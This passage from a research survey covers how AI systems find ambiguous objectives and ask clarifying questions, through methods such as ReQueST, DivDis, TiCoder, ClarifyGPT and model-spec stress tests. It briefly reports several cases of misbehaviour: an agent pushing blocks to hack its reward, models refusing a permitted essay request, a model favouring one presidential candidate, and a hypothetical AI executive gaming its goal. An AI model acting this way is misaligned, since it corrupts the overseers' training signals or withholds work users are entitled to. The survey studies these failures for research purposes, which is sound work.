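The system asks about random pixels when λ is 0 and about a sunny tank, which it can already label, when λ is 1. Only the middle setting produces a useful question. The system judges realism by similarity to the data, which is a problem because the cases worth asking about are missing from the data.

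The user labels every step of the four trajectories, the system retrains its ensemble, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. Because the trajectories include the behaviour that the model scores highest and lowest, the user can see what the model has learned before anyone deploys the agent.

### What ReQueST achieved with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, using programs with access to the right answers instead of human users. The first task was classifying handwritten digits, with only 5 to 9 in the training environment and only 0 to 4 in the test. In the second, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap, starting near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. The third was a car-racing video game with the same starting conditions in training and in the test.

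They compared ReQueST with two baselines that could ask only about situations they reached by acting in the training environment. One acted at random, and the other sought the highest reward under its current reward model. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as that of either baseline. In the navigation task, its reward model identified 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

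Much of that gap comes from the design of the task, which Reddy and colleagues describe as a sanity check. The baseline agents started in the corner opposite the trap and rarely got near it, while ReQueST could ask about any point in the square. When the researchers let a baseline ask about random points in the square too, ReQueST's only advantage was that it learned faster. So for navigation, the main benefit came from being able to ask about places the agent hadn't visited. Choosing questions carefully made a bigger difference in the racing game, where ReQueST clearly beat asking about random samples from the generative model.

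The navigation task also shows how asking about a case with high predicted reward can correct an error in the reward model. The goal was up and to the right of the starting point, and the first reward model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. ReQueST therefore queried the simulated user about the far corner, which the user labeled neutral. After a few more queries, the high-reward points were concentrated inside the goal.

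Without a distribution shift, ReQueST lost its advantage over the baselines on the digit and navigation tasks, and sometimes did worse, because real examples of the situations that matter are more useful than invented examples of others. In the racing game, however, ReQueST outperformed the baselines even without a shift. The baselines kept asking about similar stretches of driving, which seldom included the car leaving the road. Invented cases seem to help whenever the data lack something important, even if the environment hasn't changed.

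No single objective was best in every task. Leaving out uncertainty did the most consistent harm in the digit and navigation tasks, but low-reward questions mattered most in the racing game. Novelty helped at first with the digits but later hurt, because the pictures that the system measured as furthest from the training data looked to a person like more of the same digits. The best λ also varied. An intermediate value worked best for digits, navigation needed λ = 0, and the racing game went best when every imagined state had to follow from the one before. When the researchers relaxed that rule, the novelty objective sent the car into the white void beyond the edge of the map.

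### From simulated users to people

Simulated users look up the right answer, so they never get bored or misread a blurred picture. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced them with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to eat three apples in a three-dimensional arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off. The other had two red blocks, and the distance between them determined the reward the agent received, so pushing a block would corrupt the agent's training signal.

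Twenty contractors, told to avoid the dangers, spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the system learned a simulator from their recordings. Judging imagined behaviour took only another 10 hours. For each short clip, the contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The system then built 200 more, half to maximise predicted reward and half to minimise it. Rahtz and colleagues left out the uncertainty and novelty objectives, so their experiment doesn't show how well people answer questions generated with them.

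In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them by the human contractors. In the arena with blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart to give itself a permanently high reward and hardly ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

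Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure without any recordings in which a contractor had made an unsafe move. The agent's safety in use didn't change significantly, so the system did not need examples of accidents. It did need examples of situations close to one, such as the view from near the edge, which the contractor could mark as bad. Some accidents have no such situations leading up to them. In the paper's example, a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, and nothing is wrong until its grip opens.

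The type of answer mattered too. When contractors could only label moments as good, neutral or unsafe, as in the original ReQueST, the agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating, so contractors had almost nothing to label as good. Even with the richer curves, the researchers had to add a programmed bonus for eating, because otherwise the best policy would have been to stand next to an apple forever.

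The simulator is the weak point of this approach. It took sixteen times as many hours of human work as the questions, and it still wasn't faithful enough for the team to check an agent's safety by running whole episodes inside it. If the blocks were out of sight in the opening frame, the simulator generated them in arbitrary places. A contractor who marks a clip as bad is judging what the simulator drew, which may differ from what would really happen.

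### Asking the designer about whole environments

In ReQueST, the overseer rates behaviour. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot asks the engineer who writes the reward function. An engineer working on a self-driving car typically writes a reward that works on a few roads, finds a road where the car misbehaves, and revises the reward. This cycle may continue even after the car is on sale. In He and Dragan's method, the robot searches for such roads and shows them to the engineer during development.

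The method builds on inverse reward design, which treats the reward an engineer writes as evidence about what they want. Let *w*\* be the true reward. The robot assumes that an engineer who has looked at a set of environments will probably write a reward *w̃* that leads to good behaviour in those environments:

*P*(*w̃* | *w*\*) ∝ exp(β × the total true reward of the behaviour that *w̃* produces there)

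A larger β means a more reliable engineer. The formula ignores how *w̃* would work on other roads, so many candidates for the true reward remain plausible. The robot keeps a sample of them and estimates, for each candidate road, how much the engineer's next answer would reduce its uncertainty. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. Asking about a road where both would make the car drive the same way wouldn't help the robot distinguish them. But if one would make the car overtake and the other would make it wait, the answer could provide up to one bit of information, enough to identify the correct reward.

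He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated engineers, choosing roads for the information they would provide led to better rewards than choosing them at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded roads often revealed little because earlier designs had already dealt with crowding, while the car could crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

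They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. The rewards designed with the informative roads led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, on new roads. In some of the cases the experts rated as most revealing, the car broke none of the seven rules that He and Dragan used to count violations, but in several of these it narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for rule-breaking would not have found these near misses, because the rules cover only failures someone has already thought of.

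Like the KWIK learner, the method still needs realizability, meaning that some weighting of the robot's features (six in this experiment) must give the right behaviour everywhere. But an engineer who sees a puzzling near miss can add a feature that the robot lacked, and the robot can then use it to reinterpret all the earlier designs. A yes or no from an overseer can't expand the set of hypotheses in this way. The method also needs a supply of realistic environments to search, and He and Dragan give no guarantee that it will find the important ones.

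### Making the hypotheses disagree

Disagreement between hypotheses is useful only if they differ in the ways that matter. ReQueST's networks are trained on the same labels and differ only in their random starting weights, so they may all learn the same simple rule. If every network has learned to detect sun instead of tanks, they will all make the same prediction about a tank under cloud, and the uncertainty objective will not favor that case.

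Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deal with this by forcing the hypotheses apart. Their method, DivDis, trains one neural network with several *heads*, separate output layers that share everything beneath them. In their running example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. The system also has unlabelled pictures from the place where people will use it, and some of those show cows on sand. Every head must get the training labels right, but the heads should make unrelated predictions about the unlabelled pictures. The training procedure minimises

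Σᵢ *L*ₓₑₙₜ(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *L*ₘᵢ(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ *L*ᵣₑ(*f*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is the *i*th head. The first term penalises mistakes on the training labels. The middle term is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

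Penalising the mutual information between the heads' answers stops one head from simply reversing the other's answers on the new pictures. A reward for disagreement would allow this, even though the head would learn nothing about a second feature. Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that classifies the animal and one that classifies the background agree on half the pictures, and neither head's answer helps to predict the other's, so their mutual information is 0. A head and its exact opposite never agree, but each head's answer completely determines the other's, so their mutual information is 0.69, the same as for two identical heads.

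After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs Tamkin and colleagues used, after removing every training picture in which the background did not match the bird. This made the training data as ambiguous as the army's. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background on which it did worst. A plain ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Asking for labels where those two networks disagreed raised the score only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned the right rule. DivDis, whose hypotheses included the right rule, reached 82.4%.

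With four labels, DivDis also beat two other methods that had 128, both on the birds and on photographs of celebrities. The comparison flatters it somewhat, because the other methods did not learn from the unlabelled pictures, which showed that birds and backgrounds could come apart. Still, it is a large saving in an overseer's time. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of labels needed to pick the best of *N* heads when the system asks about random pictures:

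*m* = 2(log 2*N* − log δ)/Δ²

Here δ is the permitted chance of picking the wrong head, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, choosing between two heads takes 36 labels, and choosing among 1,000 takes 85. Choosing among many hypotheses therefore takes few labels, provided that the system has found them and one of them is clearly better.

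DivDis gave a smaller benefit on a problem that arose naturally. In a large collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Lee and colleagues scored each classifier on how well it ranked patients with the condition above those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DivDis raised the score from 0.717 to 0.737 for untreated patients, the ones a doctor needs help with.

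DivDis chooses its questions from existing unlabelled data, so it can find a cow in the desert only if the data already includes a photograph of one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that such methods depend heavily on the choice of unlabelled data. ReQueST can invent new cases but, unlike DivDis, has no reliable way of making its hypotheses differ.

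### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the world changes so much that familiar concepts no longer fit it. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept safely to the new conditions. The Alignment Forum post list *concept extrapolation key posts* describes this ability as "necessary and almost sufficient" for aligning AI.

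The main demonstration uses the coin test described earlier, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced in a game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues let a trained agent explore 50 of the new levels without reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. It could then show a person a typical high-scoring picture for each and get one bit of information by asking which was correct.

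| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The agent in the third row had both hypotheses but hedged instead of asking. The agent that received one answer reached the coin about six percentage points more often, though it still missed it in more than a quarter of the levels. ACE was proprietary, so the paper doesn't explain how it found the two rewards. Its advantage is that developers don't need to know beforehand that the coin's position is the problem. Those who do know have an easier remedy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to seek the coin anywhere.

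Armstrong and colleagues see asking a person as a temporary step and expect the agent to choose the right reward by itself eventually. An example in Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* suggests why he wants more than a system that asks. An AI chief executive, trained to raise a company's share price, starts making semi-sentient teddy bears from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only ones in existence and gain great status from them, as the AI had planned. Most people have no settled view about such toys. Armstrong says he could decide either way, and that a person's verdict may depend on which analogy they think of first.

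A cow in the desert is unfamiliar to the classifier but clear to the farmer. The teddy bears are unfamiliar to everyone, so an overseer asked about them would not already have an answer. ReQueST and DivDis both assume that the overseer knows the answer, and that assumption becomes less safe as the system seeks out more novel cases.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has kept the basic idea and changed how systems produce rival hypotheses, how they choose cases, and who invents them. (Other researchers apply the same idea to text and code, where a test case can be a sentence or an input to a program.)

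Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, look for concepts that fit the training data but differ on only some of the new, unlabelled inputs. DivDis pushes for independence across all of them, which suits a balanced collection but not a typical one. If the background matches the animal in 95% of the unlabelled pictures, a correct animal head and a correct background head agree 95% of the time. With equal numbers of cows and camels, their mutual information is about 0.49 nats out of a possible 0.69, so DivDis would penalise the pair it should find.

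Retraining a large model for each new hypothesis takes a lot of computation. *DIVERSE*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, avoids this by adding small adjustable layers to a trained network and searching for settings that preserve its accuracy but change its individual predictions. It found several such models for handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small colour photographs. These could serve as hypotheses for a system that asks for clarification, although two models can differ on a few blurred pictures without representing different interpretations of the task.

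*Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) offers evidence from another field on how to choose cases. It compares adversarially built environments with randomly sampled ones for training models of human behaviour meant to work across many tasks. The researchers tested the models on data from all 14 environments. Models trained on the adversarial environments had a smaller worst-case error relative to the best model at every training set size. This supports the idea that a few well-built cases can replace many ordinary ones, at least where each case yields plenty of data on what people do.

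*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a way to use disagreement between judges in training language models. The model writes at least two responses to each prompt, several judges score them, and the procedure selects the prompts on which the judges' scores differ most. Judges may also disagree more about long answers or merely difficult prompts, so the protocol includes a comparison group with the same initial scores but no selection for disagreement. ReQueST's experiments had no such control, and without one it is hard to tell whether disagreement identifies ambiguity or just difficulty.

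The closest successor to ReQueST has a person invent the cases instead of the system. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST needs a slow search for every batch of questions and keeps the user waiting. They say the same of MoP-RL, a later method that asks users to compare behaviours. In their system, DROPJ, the user drives a car around a learned simulator for a few minutes and is free to leave the road or hit things. The system cuts the recordings into clips and shows them in pairs, and the user says which clip is better and why.

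The reasons affect how much each answer counts. The system might record a preference of 1 if a user prefers a clip because the other one is unsafe, and 0.75 if the reason is ordinary. In experiments with real users, recordings made by a person greatly reduced the computing needed for training, compared with other ways of generating clips, and could also improve the agent's driving. Adding reasons could make the agent safer in the ways users mentioned, but sometimes made its performance or other kinds of safety worse.

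This is a reasonable trade-off for a racing game, where anyone can think of driving onto the grass. But it drops the part of ReQueST meant to find cases people overlook. A person at the controls will only try accidents they can imagine, and few people would think of a case like Soares's happy-looking doll.

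## Test cases for ambiguous instructions, programs and written rules

A system can also look for gaps in an objective that people state in words. This is easiest with computer programs, because the system can run a program on an unfamiliar input to see what it does. ReQueST, by contrast, needed an imperfect learned simulator to show people what might follow from an action.

### Finding an input that separates two programs

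Suppose a teacher asks a language model for a program that will "return the three highest scores". The request has at least three readings, which treat ties differently:

| Scores | Keep ties but stop at three | Count each score once | Keep everyone with a top-three score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 8, 7 |
| 9, 8, 7, 7 | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 8, 7, 7 |
| 9, 9, 8, 7 | 9, 9, 8 | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 9, 8, 7 |

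A *distinguishing input* is one on which at least two candidate programs give different outputs. The first row doesn't separate the readings, the second separates one from the other two, and the third separates all three. A system can have the model write several programs, run them on many inputs, and show the teacher an input where the outputs differ. The teacher doesn't need to read code or to have thought about ties beforehand.

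The form of the question also affects how much the system learns. If it asks whether 9, 9, 8 is the right output for the last row and the teacher says no, two readings remain. If it instead asks what the output should be, the answer identifies the correct reading. When the three readings are equally likely, the yes/no question provides 0.92 bits of information on average, and the open question provides all 1.58 bits needed to tell them apart.

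In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) choose questions by this kind of calculation. Their method has the model reason explicitly about possible solutions, then picks the question that should narrow them down the most. It resolved ambiguities better than methods in which the model reasoned only about which question to ask.

### TiCoder and ClarifyGPT

Two earlier systems established the approach. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which uses a language model to write a set of programs and a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test, then asks the user about the test that splits the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. It scores each split by dividing the smaller group by the larger, so a test that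 five of ten programs pass scores 1, and a test that only one passes scores 0.11. After each answer, TiCoder deletes the programs that contradict it.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. For each task, all the assistants started with the same five programs, and the programmer had to find the only correct one. One assistant displayed all five. The other two first asked about two tests and removed any programs that the answers ruled out.

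| Assistant | Average correctness | Average time | Reported mental load (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether a proposed output is right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks what the output should be | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant. The other difference in correctness from the first assistant and the differences in time were not significant.

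The open question is more informative in theory but seems to have been harder to answer correctly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the claim that the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0 agreed with it, but half of the programmers who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder deletes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a question.

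These results are weaker evidence about ambiguity than they seem, because the researchers explained the tasks to participants who were unsure of them, and the four wrong programs contained bugs. The programmers were mainly catching errors and didn't have to choose between reasonable readings of a request.

The researchers also ran a larger test in which a hidden correct program answered TiCoder's questions. On a set of 427 short Python problems, one yes/no question raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, from 67% to 82%. The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions across all models and problem sets, but the individual results it lists average only about 33 points. Both figures are upper bounds, since real users sometimes answer wrongly.

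ClarifyGPT (Mu, Shi et al., 2023) uses distinguishing inputs to decide whether to ask a clarifying question. A language model writes a few difficult inputs, and the system makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It then samples several programs and runs them on these inputs. If the programs all produce the same outputs, it returns one of them without asking. Otherwise it groups the programs by their outputs, shows the model one from each group, and has it write a question about the differences. For "sort a list of elements", it asked whether the order should be ascending or descending. The system adds the answer to the request and generates a new program.

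ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of the same 427 problems as ambiguous. Ten people answered its questions, an average of 2.85 per flagged problem, and GPT-4's accuracy rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. A tool that asked questions about every request reached only 73.77%. The questionnaire showed participants tests with the expected outputs, an advantage that real users lack. However, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 51.52% to 60.19%, when Mu and colleagues scored the programs on about 100 tests per problem instead of three.

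The model also needed examples of good questions. Without them, ClarifyGPT raised GPT-4's average accuracy across four problem sets by less than one percentage point in tests with simulated answers.

### Turning answers into specifications

An answer about one input leaves other inputs undecided. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes turning what users mean into rules that a computer can check. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a request to "remove duplicates" could mean returning 1, 2, 3, 4 or only the numbers that appear once, 1, 3, 4. A test records the right output for this list, but a *postcondition*, a statement that must hold after the program runs, can cover every list. For example, it could require each number in the output to appear exactly once in the input. More demanding projects can use specifications detailed enough for a computer to prove that the program meets them,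 or to generate the program from them.

These specifications can have gaps too. In one of Lahiri's examples, a model wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the output to appear in both lists, and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated check found the problem by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected them. The check needs some correct outputs to start from, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately confirm that these are correct. He also warns that sampling many candidate programs takes a lot of computation when the program is large.

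*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) criticizes ClarifyGPT for discarding the distinguishing input after using it, and proposes recording each choice in a form a computer can run. If the teacher's program came with a saved test on 9, 9, 8, 7, a later rewrite that changed how it handles ties would fail that test.

*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) extends the method to photo editing. Its tool, Socrates, learns an editing program from a user's example, such as a photograph with some faces blurred. Several programs may fit the example, including "blur faces that aren't smiling" and "blur faces without blonde hair". Socrates describes in words an imaginary picture that these programs would edit differently, and offers several answers, each matching a different interpretation. Like ReQueST, it can ask about a case that is missing from its data, but it doesn't have to generate a realistic image.

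Some researchers try to remove the ambiguity without asking. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes SpecFix, which groups sampled programs by their behaviour and rewrites the request until the model produces one kind of program more consistently. If most programs kept ties, SpecFix might add "including ties" to the teacher's request. This saves the teacher time, but the most common interpretation among the samples may not be the teacher's.

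### Questions about preferences

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* has a language model interview a user about their preferences, since a system can't run those the way it runs a program. The paper calls this method *generative active task elicitation*. The model can invent a borderline case for the user to judge, ask a yes/no question, or ask an open-ended one. For instance, one question in an interview about whether it is ever ethical to steal a loaf of bread concerned someone who could afford the bread but found the shop closed.

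The experiments covered this moral question, recommendations of online articles, and rules for which email addresses a website should accept. Each of the 388 participants had five minutes with one method. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases. The score was the change in the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, compared with when it had no information about them.

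GPT-4's questions produced better predictions than the paragraphs people wrote in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes/no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three areas, although the study was too small to confirm this for the moral question. People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a paragraph. The interviews didn't seem to change people's preferences, since both groups gave similar judgements on the new cases.

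For email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. This may be noise, but some participants described preferences they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A borderline case can expose this gap between a person's rule and their judgement by making them apply the rule.

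The researchers told GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, but it did not compare explicit hypotheses to choose them. The method therefore doesn't measure whether a question separates two plausible readings, and its only stopping rule is the five-minute limit. The paper suggests adding a measure of uncertainty or disagreement.

### Stress tests of developers' rules

AI developers write long documents, often called *model specifications* or *constitutions*, that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. Some include guidance on when a model should ask for clarification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for gaps in these documents by inventing requests in which two legitimate values conflict.

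The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request for which no answer could satisfy both values, and two variants in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one example, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with giving good business advice. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them sufficiently distinct.

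Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. A language model wrote a scale of possible responses for each of the two values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and placed every answer on both scales. The disagreement on request *x* was

*D*(*x*) = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high. Six models at 2 and six at 5 would just reach this threshold. If eleven models gave the same score, the twelfth would have to be at the opposite end of the scale. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

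Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same document, which was the only detailed one public at the time. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with the document. By majority vote, all five answers failed in 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies.

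A difficult request could also make every model fail, so the researchers read examples to see what had gone wrong. They found several kinds of problem:

- **Contradiction.** The document told models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid enabling harm. For some requests about risky information, helping broke one principle and refusing broke the other.
- **Vague terms.** Two models disagreed about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One stressed fairness and the other the market, and the judges found that both had failed to be "objective".
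- **Too little detail.** When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon, every model refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but the judges rated all the answers as compliant.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Each pair gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting outline because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The document didn't make clear whether an omission can violate a rule about factual accuracy.

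He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested single rules in a similar way in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five models whether answers in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%.

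They tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to tell every judge how to interpret the rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This often reduced disagreement. The second was to rewrite the rule. They had one model judge each case under twelve interpretive strategies and measured the entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. Another model then revised the rule to lower the average entropy across cases. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut the entropy from 0.413, about the level of an 11-to-1 split, to 0.033.

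As with SpecFix, agreement on a new wording doesn't guarantee that it expresses what the author meant. One original rule required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision required only that it not promote or condone torture. An answer that never mentions torture satisfies the revision but arguably not the original. He and colleagues chose revisions that most of their seven human reviewers considered close in meaning to the originals, and they acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that a revision matches the rule-maker's intent. A safer use of the same search would be to show the author the cases on which the interpreters disagree and ask for a decision.

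### When disagreement misleads

All these methods except the interviews treat disagreement between samples or models as a sign of ambiguity, but some disagreement is caused by errors. Suppose one of the teacher's programs has a bug and returns only two scores. ClarifyGPT would detect different outputs and might ask how many scores the teacher wanted, although the request already said three. In the experiment with 427 problems, ClarifyGPT flagged 140, but the gain in accuracy was equivalent to 42 problems. Some of the questions were probably unnecessary, and others may not have led to a correct program.

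The stress tests have the same difficulty. When an undecided voter asked which US presidential candidate to choose, xAI's Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. Zhang and colleagues class this as clear misbehaviour by the model, so asking for clarification of a rule about political neutrality would not address the problem.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a language model given clear inputs was much more likely to be wrong when its sampled answers varied in meaning than when they matched. On ambiguous inputs, the error rate was similar either way. A high disagreement score could therefore come from an ambiguous question or from a clear one that the model can't answer, so the score alone doesn't show whether a person needs to clarify anything. Adding a separate estimate of how ambiguous the input is improved the predictions of error.

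The opposite failure, which is harder to notice, occurs when all the sampled programs share the same wrong reading. If they all count each score once, no input will make their outputs differ, and a teacher who wanted to keep ties will never be asked. Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes produces the missing reading. A reading that appears in 2% of samples has a 33% chance of turning up at least once in 20 programs and an 87% chance in 100. In the TiCoder tests, the version of GPT-4 used produced no correct program in 100 attempts for about 13% of the 427 problems, so no choice of question could have identified one.

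Using several models instead of one may not help much, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agreed when both were wrong, and that more accurate models made more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

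*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a multiple-choice test. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. This suggests that a system looking for ambiguities should keep minority answers as possible readings to ask about, although model errors would then lead it to ask more clarifying questions.

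A problem in a rule can also go unnoticed because the models all behave the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusals broke the document's instruction to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, while the models appeared to be following its principle of factual accuracy. The researchers would have missed this conflict if they had looked only for disagreement between models, but they also checked the answers against the text.

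In code, too, checking the samples against an independent source can catch a misreading they all share. When a request includes an example and every sampled program contradicts it, SpecFix repairs the programs to match the example. This works only if the example covers the disputed case. If the teacher had supplied only the input 9, 8, 7, 6 and its output, every program in the first table would have passed.

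## The view that asking should follow from uncertainty about what people want

ClarifyGPT asks a question whenever its sampled programs behave differently, even if the difference hardly matters to the user. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue for a design that wouldn't need such a rule or a separate ambiguity detector. Their system's only aim is to achieve what a person wants, and it starts out unsure what that is. The person's answer would help it achieve that aim, so it has a reason to ask. When the answer would make no difference, it has a reason not to ask, because the person doesn't want pointless interruptions.

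Uncertainty leads a system to ask only if the system takes that uncertainty into account when planning. A system that maximises its best estimate of the goal has no reason to ask, because asking does nothing to advance the estimated goal. Arbital warns that maximising a best estimate can also produce bad behaviour when learning and acting are interleaved, as they must be in any system that learns from its users' answers.

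### What one question is worth

Suppose a system is considering two readings of a request. Acting on the right one is worth 10 to the user, acting on the wrong one is worth −50, and a question costs 1. If the system gives probability *p* to the likelier reading, acting on it at once is worth

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 50

If the overseer always answers correctly, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, whatever *p* is. At 90% confidence, acting without asking is worth 4, so the system asks. The two options are equal when *p* is 59/60, or about 98.3%, and above that level acting without asking is worth more.

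The threshold depends on the stakes. In general, the system should ask when

(1 − *p*) × (value of the right reading − value of the wrong one) > cost of asking

If acting on the wrong reading were worth −5,000 instead of −50, the system would keep asking until it was 99.98% confident. If it were worth 5, the system would stop asking at 80%. A KWIK learner would keep asking in both cases as long as any hypothesis it hadn't ruled out gave a different answer from the others.

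If both readings call for the same action, the answer can't change the result, so asking only loses 1. For example, a travel assistant doesn't need to know whether its user hates overnight flights if there are none on that route.

Reducing uncertainty therefore does not always improve the result, although many methods use it as a proxy for improvement. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of interrupting the person, but it measures that benefit as information about the person's goal. A question about overnight flights could look useful by that measure even if the route has none.

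*PACT* (2026) scores the robot's decision about whether to ask. The robot earns 1 for correctly going ahead without asking and −1 for wrongly doing so. Each question carries a penalty *c*, so the robot earns 1 − *c* for a necessary question and −*c* for an unnecessary one. With *c* = 0.1, a robot that maximised this reward on a single decision would ask whenever it saw less than a 63% chance that it could safely skip the question. *PACT* therefore rewards necessary questions directly, whereas the Berkeley group's approach rewards a question only through the better results it leads to.

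### Assistance games

The formal version of the idea is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined as a game between a human and a robot. It has these parts:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible goals, with starting probabilities that both players know
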